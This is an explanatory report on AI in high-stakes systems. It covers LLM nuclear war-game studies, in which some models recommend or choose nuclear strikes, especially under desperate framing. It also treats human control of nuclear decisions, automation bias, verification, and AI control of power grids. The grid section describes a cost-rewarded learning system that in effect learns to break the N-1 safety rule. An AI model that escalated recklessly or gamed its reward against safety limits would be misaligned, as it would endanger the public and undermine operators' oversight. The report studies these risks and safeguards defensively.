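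A list of five options can also force a model into an answer it would not otherwise give. To check this, Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to the list in 17 scenarios and asked any model that chose it to propose something else. The models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers (19%) and in 28 of 72 answers on the other subjects (39%). On arms control, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperating under certain conditions, which the original list did not allow.

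Most of the 40 proposals combined listed options or attached conditions to them, and only one had a nuclear element. The two specialists who had written the scenarios compared each proposal with the option the same model had usually recommended before. For 28 proposals, at least one specialist judged that option the closest match. Of the other 12, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards force. The original list therefore seems to have distorted the escalation answers only moderately, but 64 answers from eight prompts is a small sample, and someone who had not written the options might have judged the proposals differently.

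### Why GPT-5.2 looks so different in the two studies

GPT-5.2 is the only model that appears in both studies in the same version. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 64% of its games in Payne's tournament, but recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 of its answers in the benchmark. The difference must come largely from how the studies were designed.

Payne's rates are high partly because he counts games in which something happened at least once, and his games lasted about 16 turns on average, giving a model many chances. A model with a 5% chance of choosing a nuclear strike on each turn would choose at least one in 56% of 16-turn games, since 1 − 0.95<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.56. If two such models played each other, at least one of them would do so in about 81% of games.

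Based on Payne's figures, actions at the level of tactical nuclear use or higher made up roughly 4% to 11% of all choices, which is much less striking than 95% of games. Both sides acted on every turn, so the tournament contained about 650 choices. Payne could observe the response to only 28 choices at that level. Choices on the final turn of a game had no observable response, and across the 21 games these could add at most 42 more.

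At least 268 of the 650 choices in Payne's simulations, or 41%, involved some kind of nuclear action, usually a threat or a signal. That is far above the benchmark's 8% to 23%. Payne's ladder includes milder signals than the benchmark does, but this difference in counting does not explain the whole gap.

The rest of the gap probably has several causes. Payne's models played leaders trying to win, while the benchmark's played advisers with nothing to gain. Each model in the tournament also faced an opponent that was escalating, so each side's threats gave the other a reason to go further. The benchmark describes a crisis only once, with no further turns. Payne's ladder also let a model move up gradually to a single tactical strike on a military target, whereas the nuclear option in the benchmark's example about China is a first strike.

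Researchers could separate these causes by changing one at a time. For example, they might put the benchmark's five options into Payne's game, or have GPT-5.2 advise a leader in that game instead of playing one.

### What carries over to real advice

Neither of the two nuclear studies can establish ChinaTalk's claim that AI systems in war games are "more trigger-happy than humans", because neither had people do the same task. Payne compares his results with history, in which no leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. But he notes that the historical record includes only crises that ended without nuclear use, so it may exaggerate human restraint. A fairer comparison would have military officers and former officials play his game under the same rules. If they also used nuclear weapons in most games, the results would reflect the game more than any tendency specific to AI.

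The role a model plays also affects its choices. Payne's prompts told the model to be a leader with a particular personality, and the leader of State Beta had a high tolerance for risk. A model that plays a reckless leader convincingly will make reckless choices, even if it would not make them outside that role. The benchmark is closer to real advice because it addresses the model as an adviser, but it asks for one letter from a list. A staff officer would be more likely to ask for a summary of the intelligence or the pros and cons of several plans. Neither study tests whether a model would leave out an important option or describe weak evidence as strong.

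The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a military AI system would recommend a nuclear strike. That system would have its own instructions and documents, and Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each such system separately. It would probably also use a newer model, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released new ones since Payne's tournament. The language of the question can also change the answer. Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. Payne used only English, as did Jensen and colleagues.

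The inconsistency is more likely to carry over, because the benchmark found it in all eight models and it does not depend on anyone trying to win. Shrivastava and colleagues had already found in 2024 that rewording a military crisis, or running it again, changed what models decided. An organisation that used a language model for such advice could ask every question many times, shuffle the options, and show the commander all the answers. This would show when the model was close to recommending something else, but not which answer was right. Five runs of one model are a poor substitute for five advisers, because they share the same training and can all make the same mistake. Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also recommended nuclear use most often.

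GPT-5.2 became more willing to choose nuclear options in both studies when the prompt made the situation more desperate, though the change was large in the tournament and small in the benchmark. A briefing during a suspected nuclear attack would contain a real deadline and a threat to the country's survival, so a developer who had tested a model only on calm questions would not know how it behaved when its advice could do the most harm. The developer could test this fairly easily by giving the model the same crisis with and without a deadline, and with and without a warning that defeat would be final.

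## Whether human control of nuclear decisions is a real check

Governments that bring AI into their nuclear forces usually promise that a person will still make the decision. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly said something similar. But a person who believes a false warning can order a disastrous strike as easily as a machine can. The promise's value depends on which steps it covers and whether the person could tell that something was wrong.

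### What governments have promised

In January 2021, a US government commission urged nuclear-armed states to affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's survey of July 2026 collects what those states have said since. Some states promise only that humans will decide whether to use the weapons, while others also promise human control over the work that informs the decision.

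| State | Main statements | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nuclear Posture Review, 2022; report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use |
| United Kingdom | AI strategy and joint paper with the United States and France, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision; "human political control" of the weapons at all times |
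| France | The same joint paper, cited again in 2026 | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision |
| Pakistan | Blueprint of a 2024 summit on military AI; statement to the UN | Informing and executing, in the blueprint; only decisions on use, in its own statement |
| China | Meeting with President Biden, 2024; white paper, 2025 | The decision to use nuclear weapons; "ultimate responsibility" for humans in weapons systems generally |
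| India | Statements of February and October 2026 | Decisions about nuclear weapons, including their use |
| Russia | Report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, 2026 | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgment, with no particular action named |

Israel and North Korea have made no such promise. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it would struggle to explain publicly how it controls them. More states have made the promise recently. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), an October 2025 report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), still listed Russia and India among the states without a clear official position. India has since stated its view twice, most recently on 19 October 2026, when an Indian member of parliament told a UN committee that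 "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

Suppose a warning program mistakes a satellite launch for an attack, nobody checks its output, and a president who believes it orders retaliation. This would not break the commitment that Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024, because a human made the decision. It also would not violate section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025, in which Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The officers who carried out the order would have taken such actions. Only a promise that covers "informing" decisions gives anyone grounds to object to the unchecked program.

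The American version of that promise has changed slightly. In 2022 it covered only "critical" actions, but the May 2026 version drops that word. The new wording could be stricter, because officials can no longer exempt a step by calling it uncritical. It could also be looser, because one officer who reads a summary at the end might count as the human in the loop for the whole process. The Arms Control Association treats the new sentence as reaffirming the old policy.

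Some reasons officials give for keeping humans in control may not last. Su and colleagues quote the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, who said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He said this was partly because the technology had not been fully studied, a reason that would no longer apply if it improved. He also said that such powerful weapons need constant human attention, which would still be true.

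Russia objects to putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. The objection is fair, but it also applies to Russia's own promise of a "decisive role" for humans. That promise is too vague for anyone to say which uses of AI would break it.

A 2023 draft of the US-led political declaration on military AI contained a sentence on human control of nuclear decisions, but the final text does not mention nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues report that officials of states without nuclear weapons had raised a different objection, that the principle might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Human control is meant to prevent a launch that no properly informed leader would have ordered, and it does not stop a leader who wants to launch.

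### What a person needs to catch a mistake

States have discussed human control in more detail for autonomous conventional weapons. According to a 2024 UN report on those talks, summarised by Su and colleagues, operators need enough information about the weapon and its surroundings to exercise judgement. They must also be able to limit its targets and duration of use, change its mission, and switch it off. For a person who receives a nuclear warning or a recommendation to launch, this means having time, independent evidence, an understanding of the system's output and the freedom to refuse. That person can lose any of these while keeping the same title and formal authority.

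Time to review is the part of human control that is easiest to lose. Suppose an officer reviews 200 software alerts in an eight-hour shift, or almost two and a half minutes for each. If better sensors raise the number to 2,000, the officer has about 14 seconds for each but still formally approves every one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that human control means much once people have to rely on AI to keep up. Daryl Kimball notes in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that US Strategic Command already calls AI and machine learning "integral" to its mission. Kimball worries about oversight of the war plans as well as the final decision, since officers could approve a plan too quickly long before a crisis.

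Delay can be useful in itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists, at which one panelist argued that slow, human diplomacy gives rivals a chance to show restraint. A system that removes every delay may leave them without that chance.

Independent evidence is what made the difference in the false alarms of the Cold War, when officers could compare a warning with other sensors. To see why it matters, suppose that the software's alarm means a 9% chance of a real attack, as in the earlier example where the satellite and the radar shared some of their errors. An officer then has to confirm the alarm. The rates here are invented:

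| How the officer decides | Share of real attacks confirmed | Share of false alarms confirmed | Chance of attack once the officer confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks separate data | 95% | 10% | about 48% |
| Approves every alarm | 100% | 100% | 9% |
| Distrusts the software and rejects half its alarms at random | 50% | 50% | 9% |

The officer who checks separate data raises the probability from 9% to 48%. The other two add no information, and the distrustful one also misses half of all real attacks. A president who heard that "an officer has confirmed the warning" would not know which kind of officer it was.

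Shanahan warns that leaders may not know their evidence comes from a machine. Two agencies might give a president the same assessment because both had used the same language model to summarise the same intercepted messages. The president would then mistake one source for two. Shanahan wants national security leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. With that disclosure, the president would know to ask for another source, but this would help only if one existed.

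To understand the output, the officer mainly needs to know what data the system used, when it tends to fail, and how to see the original readings, rather than how a neural network works. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* identifies confabulation, in which a generative model presents false content with confidence, as a particular concern. A fluent explanation could make this worse, because the officer might check whether the explanation makes sense instead of whether it is true. The Nuclear Threat Initiative adds that the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. So there may be nobody who can tell the officer in advance which situations will cause the system to make mistakes.

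An officer's freedom to refuse depends on incentives as much as rules. An officer who overrules the software and misses an attack has made a personal mistake, whereas one who accepts a false alarm can blame the software. Su and colleagues mention that a French defence ethics committee wants clear chains of responsibility for military functions that use AI. That is sensible, but it could discourage refusals if commanders hold officers responsible for overruling the machine and not for obeying it. The system's design also matters. If a warning goes up the chain unless somebody cancels it within 30 seconds, doing nothing counts as agreement.

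### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but sometimes missed an event. When it did, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. Some students also followed the aid's wrong advice when it contradicted instruments they knew were accurate.

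Both groups could see the same instruments, so the students with the aid had independent evidence but had stopped looking at it carefully. A separate radar screen in a warning centre may fail as a safeguard for the same reason.

In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a military version of the problem on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. If officers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them too trusting. But the participants were members of the public, and their answers had no real consequences.

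People also often make the opposite mistake of trusting machines too little. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use its forecasts, even if they had also seen it outperform a human. Officers in a warning centre could easily develop the same distrust, because nearly every alarm they see will be false. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese security scholar cited by Su and colleagues, fears that in an emergency people would doubt the decisions of AI in nuclear control systems because they could not see how it reached them.

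People can also fail to benefit from a language model's advice, even when the model performs better than they do. In a trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to diagnose difficult cases and gave half of them access to GPT-4. The doctors with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. Some doctors may have rejected good advice, and others may not have asked the model the right questions.

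These experiments show that adding a person to a system can leave the system's errors in place or add new ones, though none of them involved missile-warning officers who thought they might be under attack. Officers need to be better at distinguishing correct warnings from false ones, which is how the first and third officers in the table differ. Telling them to trust AI less would not solve the problem, because they would also reject more correct warnings.

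Testers can measure this by showing officers a mixture of right and wrong outputs and counting how many of each they accept. The specialists at the February meeting wanted evaluators to test the whole team of humans and AI in this way instead of the model alone. If an officer correctly rejects 29 false alarms in a row, testers can be 95% confident that the officer accepts fewer than one in ten, since 0.9<sup>29</sup> ≈ 0.047. To show a rate below one in a hundred, they would need 299 correct rejections in a row. Tests of this size are achievable, unlike the centuries of operation it would take to prove that an automatic launch system was safe.

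It is difficult to make the test realistic. Officers who know they are in an exercise will look for tricks. Testers could slip simulated alarms into ordinary shifts unannounced, but this could set off a real alert, as happened in 1979 when a simulated attack accidentally appeared on NORAD's live screens. Testing in a separate copy of the warning centre would be safer but less realistic.

### What each safeguard would catch

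The United States conducted an independent fail-safe review of its nuclear systems in 2022. Su and colleagues, like the Nuclear Threat Initiative, want future reviews to cover AI, including technical failures in the models and threats to information security. Such a review is well suited to finding connections that nobody had mapped. Reviewers might discover that a targeting database now takes its entries from a program an intelligence agency bought for another purpose. The review is less likely to reveal how the program would behave in a crisis. It could also go out of date as soon as the developer updated the model, so a major update should probably trigger a new review of the affected parts.

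The Federation of American Scientists' risk assessment framework would assess individual systems. It would test a model for confabulation on data similar to what it would use in service, simulate attacks on it, and study how operators respond. The memo warns that operators who defer too much can drift from making decisions to watching the machine make them, or from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop." Tests could detect that drift, which a reviewer reading the official procedures would miss.

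Under this plan, US Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would carry out the assessments together. Strategic Command knows the work best, but it also wants the tools, so it has a reason to pass them. The memo proposes that the AI office and DARPA join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the body that approves requirements for the US arsenal. That would add expertise but no outsiders. An independent fail-safe review could check the assessors' work.

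People can also start using a tool for more important jobs after it has passed its tests. Suppose a program approved to predict when radar equipment will need repair starts to estimate how reliable each radar is, and officers then use those estimates to decide which warnings to believe. The policy options that the Federation of American Scientists drew from the February meeting include "firebreaks", rules that would require a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation before a support tool moved closer to a decision. Firebreaks would work best against formal changes of use, because an officer in a crisis could informally start consulting the repair program without seeking authorisation.

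Bans are simplest when they target full delegation. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2023 would have prohibited spending federal money "to launch a nuclear weapon using an autonomous weapons system". Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an achievable near-term goal, since no such system is thought to be in operation. The ban might have to include any uncrewed vehicle that could carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because otherwise a state could call its vehicle conventional. Russia's Poseidon, reportedly a nuclear-armed underwater drone, is an obvious test case. These bans would not affect a program that only advises a president, even if its advice is bad.

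A separate warning channel without AI would catch errors that start in the AI. Officers would receive at least one satellite feed and one radar feed through simple, well-tested software, and they would investigate if the feeds disagreed with the AI's assessment. This would protect against the shared errors that made the second sensor almost useless in the earlier example. But the government would have to maintain two systems and train people to use the older one, which budget officials might eventually see as a duplicate. The separate channel also wouldn't catch faults in the sensors. Participants in the February meeting recommended redundant systems more generally, wherever AI might increase nuclear risks.

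Su and colleagues raise the idea of a shutdown mechanism, modelled on a promise that technology companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In a warning system, this would be safe only if officers could still do their job without the program. Switching off a faulty program during an alarm would remove the bad information, but officers who had come to depend on it would have no other way to judge whether the attack was real.

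Other SIPRI options involve agreements between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for encounters at sea in 1972 and for dangerous military activities in 1989, and Su and colleagues think similar rules could cover AI-enabled submarines and aircraft. Such rules would leave warning systems fewer ambiguous events to interpret. Su and colleagues also propose improving crisis hotlines, which would give a president information that had not passed through the president's own software. The other side might lie, but a leader facing a doubtful warning could at least ask about it if there was time to call.

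These proposals have different weaknesses, so a government could sensibly combine several of them. If it could adopt only one, the separate channel would probably help most in the minutes after a false alarm, because it would give the officers something to check the warning against. Reviews and tests would matter more for advice and planning, where errors may go unnoticed for months.

### Could one state check another's software?

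Other countries would find promises of human control more convincing if they could verify them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors distinguished two Soviet missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. The missiles carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted.

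Fujimoto and Benz point out that inspectors have no comparable measurement for AI. Nothing they could detect from outside a command bunker would show whether its computers need a person's approval to send a launch order. Even if they went inside and read the code, they could miss a hidden rule. A neural network would be even harder to check, because its behaviour depends on a huge number of learned values instead of readable instructions. Some researchers try to work out what these values do, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

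Even a perfect inspection would apply only to the program the inspectors saw, and the host country could replace it an hour later. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, can show that two copies of a program are identical without revealing their contents. But the inspectors would have to trust the computer that calculated the fingerprint. A match would also show only that the program had not changed, which is not very useful unless the inspectors already knew what it did.

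The host country would have good reason to refuse inspection anyway, because an inspector who understood a launch system well enough to certify it might also understand how to disable it. Even if the country agreed, inspectors could never prove that it had no other system hidden elsewhere.

Governments might be able to verify more by inspecting physical equipment. A country could show inspectors that its launch circuit has a gap that only two people turning keys can close, and that no computer can bypass it. Inspectors could also check whether a submarine or bomber has a crew. These checks would give some evidence about who carries out a launch, but none about who or what produced the warning. The promise to keep humans in charge of "informing" the decision is therefore the hardest to verify, although it covers the steps where AI is most likely to be used.

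Many arms control agreements would fail without verification, because a country that disarms as promised suffers if its rival cheats. Human control depends less on verification when a government's submarines can survive an attack, because that government benefits from preventing its own accidental launches even if its rival takes no such care. Verification matters more when a government fears that its forces will not survive and that a rival's automated system will act before its own leaders can. Such a government would benefit most from reassurance, but it also has the most reason to keep its own systems secret.

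Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal limits on military AI, and they recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. A state could publish which of its nuclear functions use AI, explain how it tests them, or invite foreign officers to watch an exercise. It could still lie, but a detailed public statement gives legislators and officials at home something to enforce, and a government might find it embarrassing to contradict later.

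### Diplomacy up to the end of 2026

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the possible risks of AI in nuclear command, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution demanded human control and oversight until nuclear weapons are eliminated. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

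Britain, France and the United States therefore voted against a demand that closely resembles their own promises. The vote does not show that they intend to remove humans from nuclear decisions, because the resolution also opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which few nuclear-armed governments would want to endorse. Mennesson and Harjani link the vote to the longstanding difficulty of regulating how these states use their nuclear weapons. A government can reinterpret a promise it wrote alone more easily than one that other countries helped to write.

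On 6 November 2025, a UN committee passed the nuclear resolution by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, and a broader resolution on military AI by 166 to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States and Russia opposed both. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so even a unanimous vote would have left each government to decide what human control required.

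States had another chance to agree on common wording on human control at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference. The United States, Russia and France had each mentioned human control in their national reports beforehand. But the conference ended in May without a consensus, as Jiji Press reported in *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so those reports remained separate national statements.

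In October 2026, the UN was launching an initiative on the military uses of AI, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with an agreement to hold more talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, had weakened the outcome and left open whether any future rules would be binding. At a conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to The Times of Israel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of weapons*.

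The most important bilateral commitment is still the one that Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear powers about how to put the principle into practice. US–China talks on AI could start with what the 2024 commitment leaves unspecified. For example, each government could say whether a human must review a missile warning before it reaches the leader, and whether the reviewer must be able to see data that no AI has processed. Neither would have to reveal its software to answer. The answers would be hard to verify, but they would show whether Washington and Beijing mean the same thing by human control.

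## How electricity and water systems are run and what AI can be given

Engineers automated most of the operation of electricity grids and waterworks long before modern AI. So the choice now is mostly about which kind of machine should run these services, and it depends on what would stop a learned model when it makes a mistake.

### The layers of a power system

A grid stores very little electricity, so generation has to match demand from moment to moment. Any mismatch changes the frequency of the alternating current, which operators try to hold at 60 cycles per second in North America and 50 in most other places. When demand exceeds generation, the turbines slow and the frequency falls. If it falls far enough, generators disconnect to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse.

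Utilities deal with this in layers that work at very different speeds:

| Time available | What acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| About a tenth of a second | Protective relays | Detect a short circuit and open breakers to disconnect the damaged line or machine |
| Seconds to minutes | Automatic frequency control | Raises or lowers the output of generators and batteries |
| Minutes to hours | Operators with dispatch software | Decide how much each plant produces and redirect power around faults |
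| The day before | Planners with forecasting and scheduling software | Decide which plants will be ready to run |

Suppose a large generator breaks down. Relays disconnect it almost immediately. The grid's frequency starts to fall, and within seconds the controls on batteries and other turbines respond by increasing their output. A central computer then sends out new output targets every few seconds until the frequency is back to normal. Over the next few minutes, operators start up reserve plants so that the fast-acting ones are free to deal with another failure. They can do this only if planners arranged the day before to have enough plants ready.

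Protective relays have to act without human approval, because a fault would do its damage before a person could read the screen. Engineers can trust them to do this because they follow simple rules, such as opening a breaker when the current exceeds a set value, and a technician can test one by feeding it a known current. Their long record of safe operation is therefore not evidence that a learned model would be safe in the same role.

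A water plant is slower and simpler than an electricity grid. In a repeating loop, a sensor measures the chlorine in the treated water, and a controller compares the reading with a target and adjusts the speed of a dosing pump. The main difficulty is delay. If water takes 20 minutes to flow from the pump to the sensor, a controller that keeps raising the dose until the reading changes will overshoot badly. Similar loops start the supply pumps when a tank runs low and stop them when it is full. A full tank can supply a town for hours, so staff usually have time to notice a fault. Engineers can also choose a dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose, even at full speed.

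### Where utilities use AI

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load and roughly 1,250 generating units. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two current uses of machine learning. One tool forecasts how much energy batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. The other looks for unusual market prices, such as sudden spikes or gaps between locations. Both tools produce information rather than operate breakers or power plants.

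The paper's larger ambition is for automation with AI to improve real-time control in the future. It describes how reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, could balance supply and demand. But it treats large language models mainly as support for experts, because they were trained on little specialised data about power systems, lack safety guardrails and are not adapted to the laws of physics. ERCOT also says that power engineers hesitate to trust recommendations from models whose reasoning they cannot follow.

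*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, says that grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines, predict changes in supply and demand, and isolate faults. Isolating a fault would be direct control, but the report's source for this is an article by Plexigrid, a company that sells grid software, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is. A more specific example in the report is Dairyland Power Cooperative, an American utility that built its own generative AI system, VoltWrite, and offers it to other rural cooperatives. In one use, field inspectors connect to VoltWrite through augmented-reality glasses, which may help them with inspections but does not give the AI control of the grid.

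The most detailed official account is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA reports that utilities typically use predictive models close to the equipment and language models in the business offices. Many of the predictive models give advice, such as when a machine will need repair. But some modern controllers also run small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. AI therefore already has a little direct control, though CISA mixes established uses with potential ones and does not say how many utilities have each.

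AI that only gives advice can still cause harm, because decisions based on a forecast at one layer limit what the next layer can do. If demand is 80,000 megawatts (MW), an error of 3% is 2,400 MW, the output of two or three large power plants. Suppose a model underestimates tomorrow evening's demand by that much, and planners leave several slow-starting plants switched off. Operators may then be unable to start the plants in time, even though a human approved the schedule and the model controlled no equipment.

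Utilities can at least measure this kind of error. They can run a new model beside the old method for a year without acting on its forecasts, and compare both with actual demand in all 8,760 hours. They should report the worst hours separately from the average, because a model that cut the typical error from 2% to 1.5% but failed in a severe winter storm would not be worth adopting.

AI data centres may also make past data a poorer guide for the AI models that utilities are buying to predict the grid. Stewart and colleagues point out that a data centre's demand depends on how much computing its customers want, not on the weather or the time of day. A forecasting model trained before many data centres arrived would gradually become less accurate, which engineers call model drift.

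### Surviving the loss of any one component

Operators try to run a grid so that it can lose any single line, generator or transformer without overloading the rest. Engineers call this the N-1 rule because a system of N components must still work with one missing.

Suppose two parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, connect a city to distant power plants. If each line is carrying 60 MW and one trips, the other must take all 120 MW. It overheats, its relay disconnects it, and the city loses the power from both lines. The safe total is therefore 100 MW, or 50 MW on each line, although together they are rated at 200 MW. With *n* identical lines of capacity *C* that share the load equally, the safe total is (*n* − 1) × *C*.

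The rule costs money. Suppose the city needs 120 MW, distant power costs $20 per megawatt-hour and local power costs $50:

| Plan | Cost per hour | If one line trips |
|---|---|---|
| 120 MW over the lines | $2,400 | The other line overloads and trips too |
| 100 MW over the lines, 20 MW from local plants | $3,000 | The other line carries 100 MW and the city keeps its supply |

An optimiser that ignored the rule would save $600 an hour, or about $5.3 million a year. If no line tripped during a year-long trial, it would cost less than the cautious plan in every hour. A developer who rewarded a learning system only for low costs would in effect be training it to break the rule, and such a trial would not reveal the problem.

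The remedy is to simulate the loss of each component in turn and reject any plan that would overload what remains. Grid operators already have conventional programs for this process, which is called contingency analysis. The real rule is more flexible than the example. If the remaining line could safely carry 120 MW for 15 minutes, and the operators were sure they could start local plants within that time, they might allow 120 MW from the beginning. But then the city's supply would depend on the operators knowing at once that a line had tripped.

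### The blackout of August 2003

In the early afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarm program at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without any notice, so operators did not know it had failed. The program, called the Alarm and Event Processing Routine, was supposed to give them visual and audible indications of events (IT World Canada). The Register (2004) reports that the official investigation listed the silent failure among the direct causes of a blackout that cut off power to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada.

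When an alarm program fails silently, the screen looks the same as it does when nothing is wrong. Before the blackout, three high-voltage lines went out of service after touching trees. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, the operators were unaware of this and "took no action" that might have contained the problem. The alarm program was not AI, but AI could easily mislead people in the same way.

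Under the N-1 rule, FirstEnergy's operators should have adjusted the grid after each loss so that it could survive the next one. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* concludes that FirstEnergy failed to do this because it did not use effective contingency analysis. The operators also had some evidence that did not depend on the alarms. As early as 1:13 p.m., one of them was worried about low voltage and asked for help raising it.

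NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the report of the North American body that oversees grid reliability, attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, not to events such as "the alarm processor failed". This is compatible with the official list of causes. Software will sometimes fail, and a well-run utility would have arranged to find out when it did. But managers can prepare for a failure only if they think of it, and they expected the alarm program to tell them about failures.

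As a simple safeguard, the alarm program can send a regular signal to a separate device, which sounds an alarm if the signal stops. The signal needs its own format, because NORAD's false alarm of June 1980 began when a faulty chip altered test messages that looked like attack reports. If the alarm program were a learned model, this safeguard would show only that it was running. A model that had learned to filter out nuisance alarms might keep running while it discarded a kind of alarm it had never seen. To catch that, the utility would have to feed it known faults from time to time and check that the operators were alerted.

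### Keeping an AI within limits

Engineers could let an AI control equipment directly if other systems kept it within limits it could not change. For the two lines to the city, this might work as follows:

1. The model proposes an action, such as raising the total flow from 90 to 110 MW.
2. A conventional program calculates the flow on every line after the change, then repeats the calculation with each component removed. It finds that one line would have to carry 110 MW alone, and rejects the proposal.
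3. Relays with their own sensors and fixed settings remain separate from both programs, and disconnect an overloaded line whatever the programs do.
4. If the model's proposals keep failing the check, or stop arriving, control passes to conventional automation or to an operator.

This design is attractive because nobody has to understand the model. The checking program uses known equations, and engineers can test it separately. When the program rejects a proposal, another must replace it, because demand keeps changing and leaving every setting alone may also be unsafe. This is why CISA recommends mechanisms that return a process to traditional automation or manual control, with set thresholds for when to switch. It also recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI does not become a permanent way in for hackers.

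The limits should be stricter where a mistake could do more harm. Stewart and colleagues suggest that high-consequence actions, such as protecting equipment autonomously, may need fallback systems and manual control, while a utility can automate its customers' energy reports more freely. CISA advises caution with any AI that acts directly, since a problem may get worse before operators notice it.

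Manual control has worked under attack. In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews restored power within hours, largely by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. This required staff who knew how to operate the equipment manually. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode those skills, and automation bias may make staff slow to take over. A utility could maintain the skills by regularly running a shift without the AI, though it would lose some efficiency each time.

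### What the limits miss

The checking program can approve an unsafe change if its information is wrong. Suppose the two lines carry 100 MW in total but faulty sensors report 80 MW. The model proposes another 20 MW, the checker calculates a safe total of 100 MW, and the real flow rises to 120 MW. Both programs make the same mistake because they read the same sensors, much as the satellite and radar in the warning example could share an error. Operators can often catch a single bad sensor because the power entering a line has to match the power leaving it, apart from small losses. An attacker who understood the grid would try to alter all the related readings so that they still match. CISA suggests training staff to check the AI's output against other instruments and their own senses.

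The checker also relies on a model of the network, which may be wrong. If a crew disconnects a line and nobody updates the model, the checker will treat the line as still in service. The ratings can be wrong too. The first of the three lines that FirstEnergy lost in 2003 was carrying less than half its rated load when it sagged into a tree, so a checker that compared the flow with the rating would have approved that flow.

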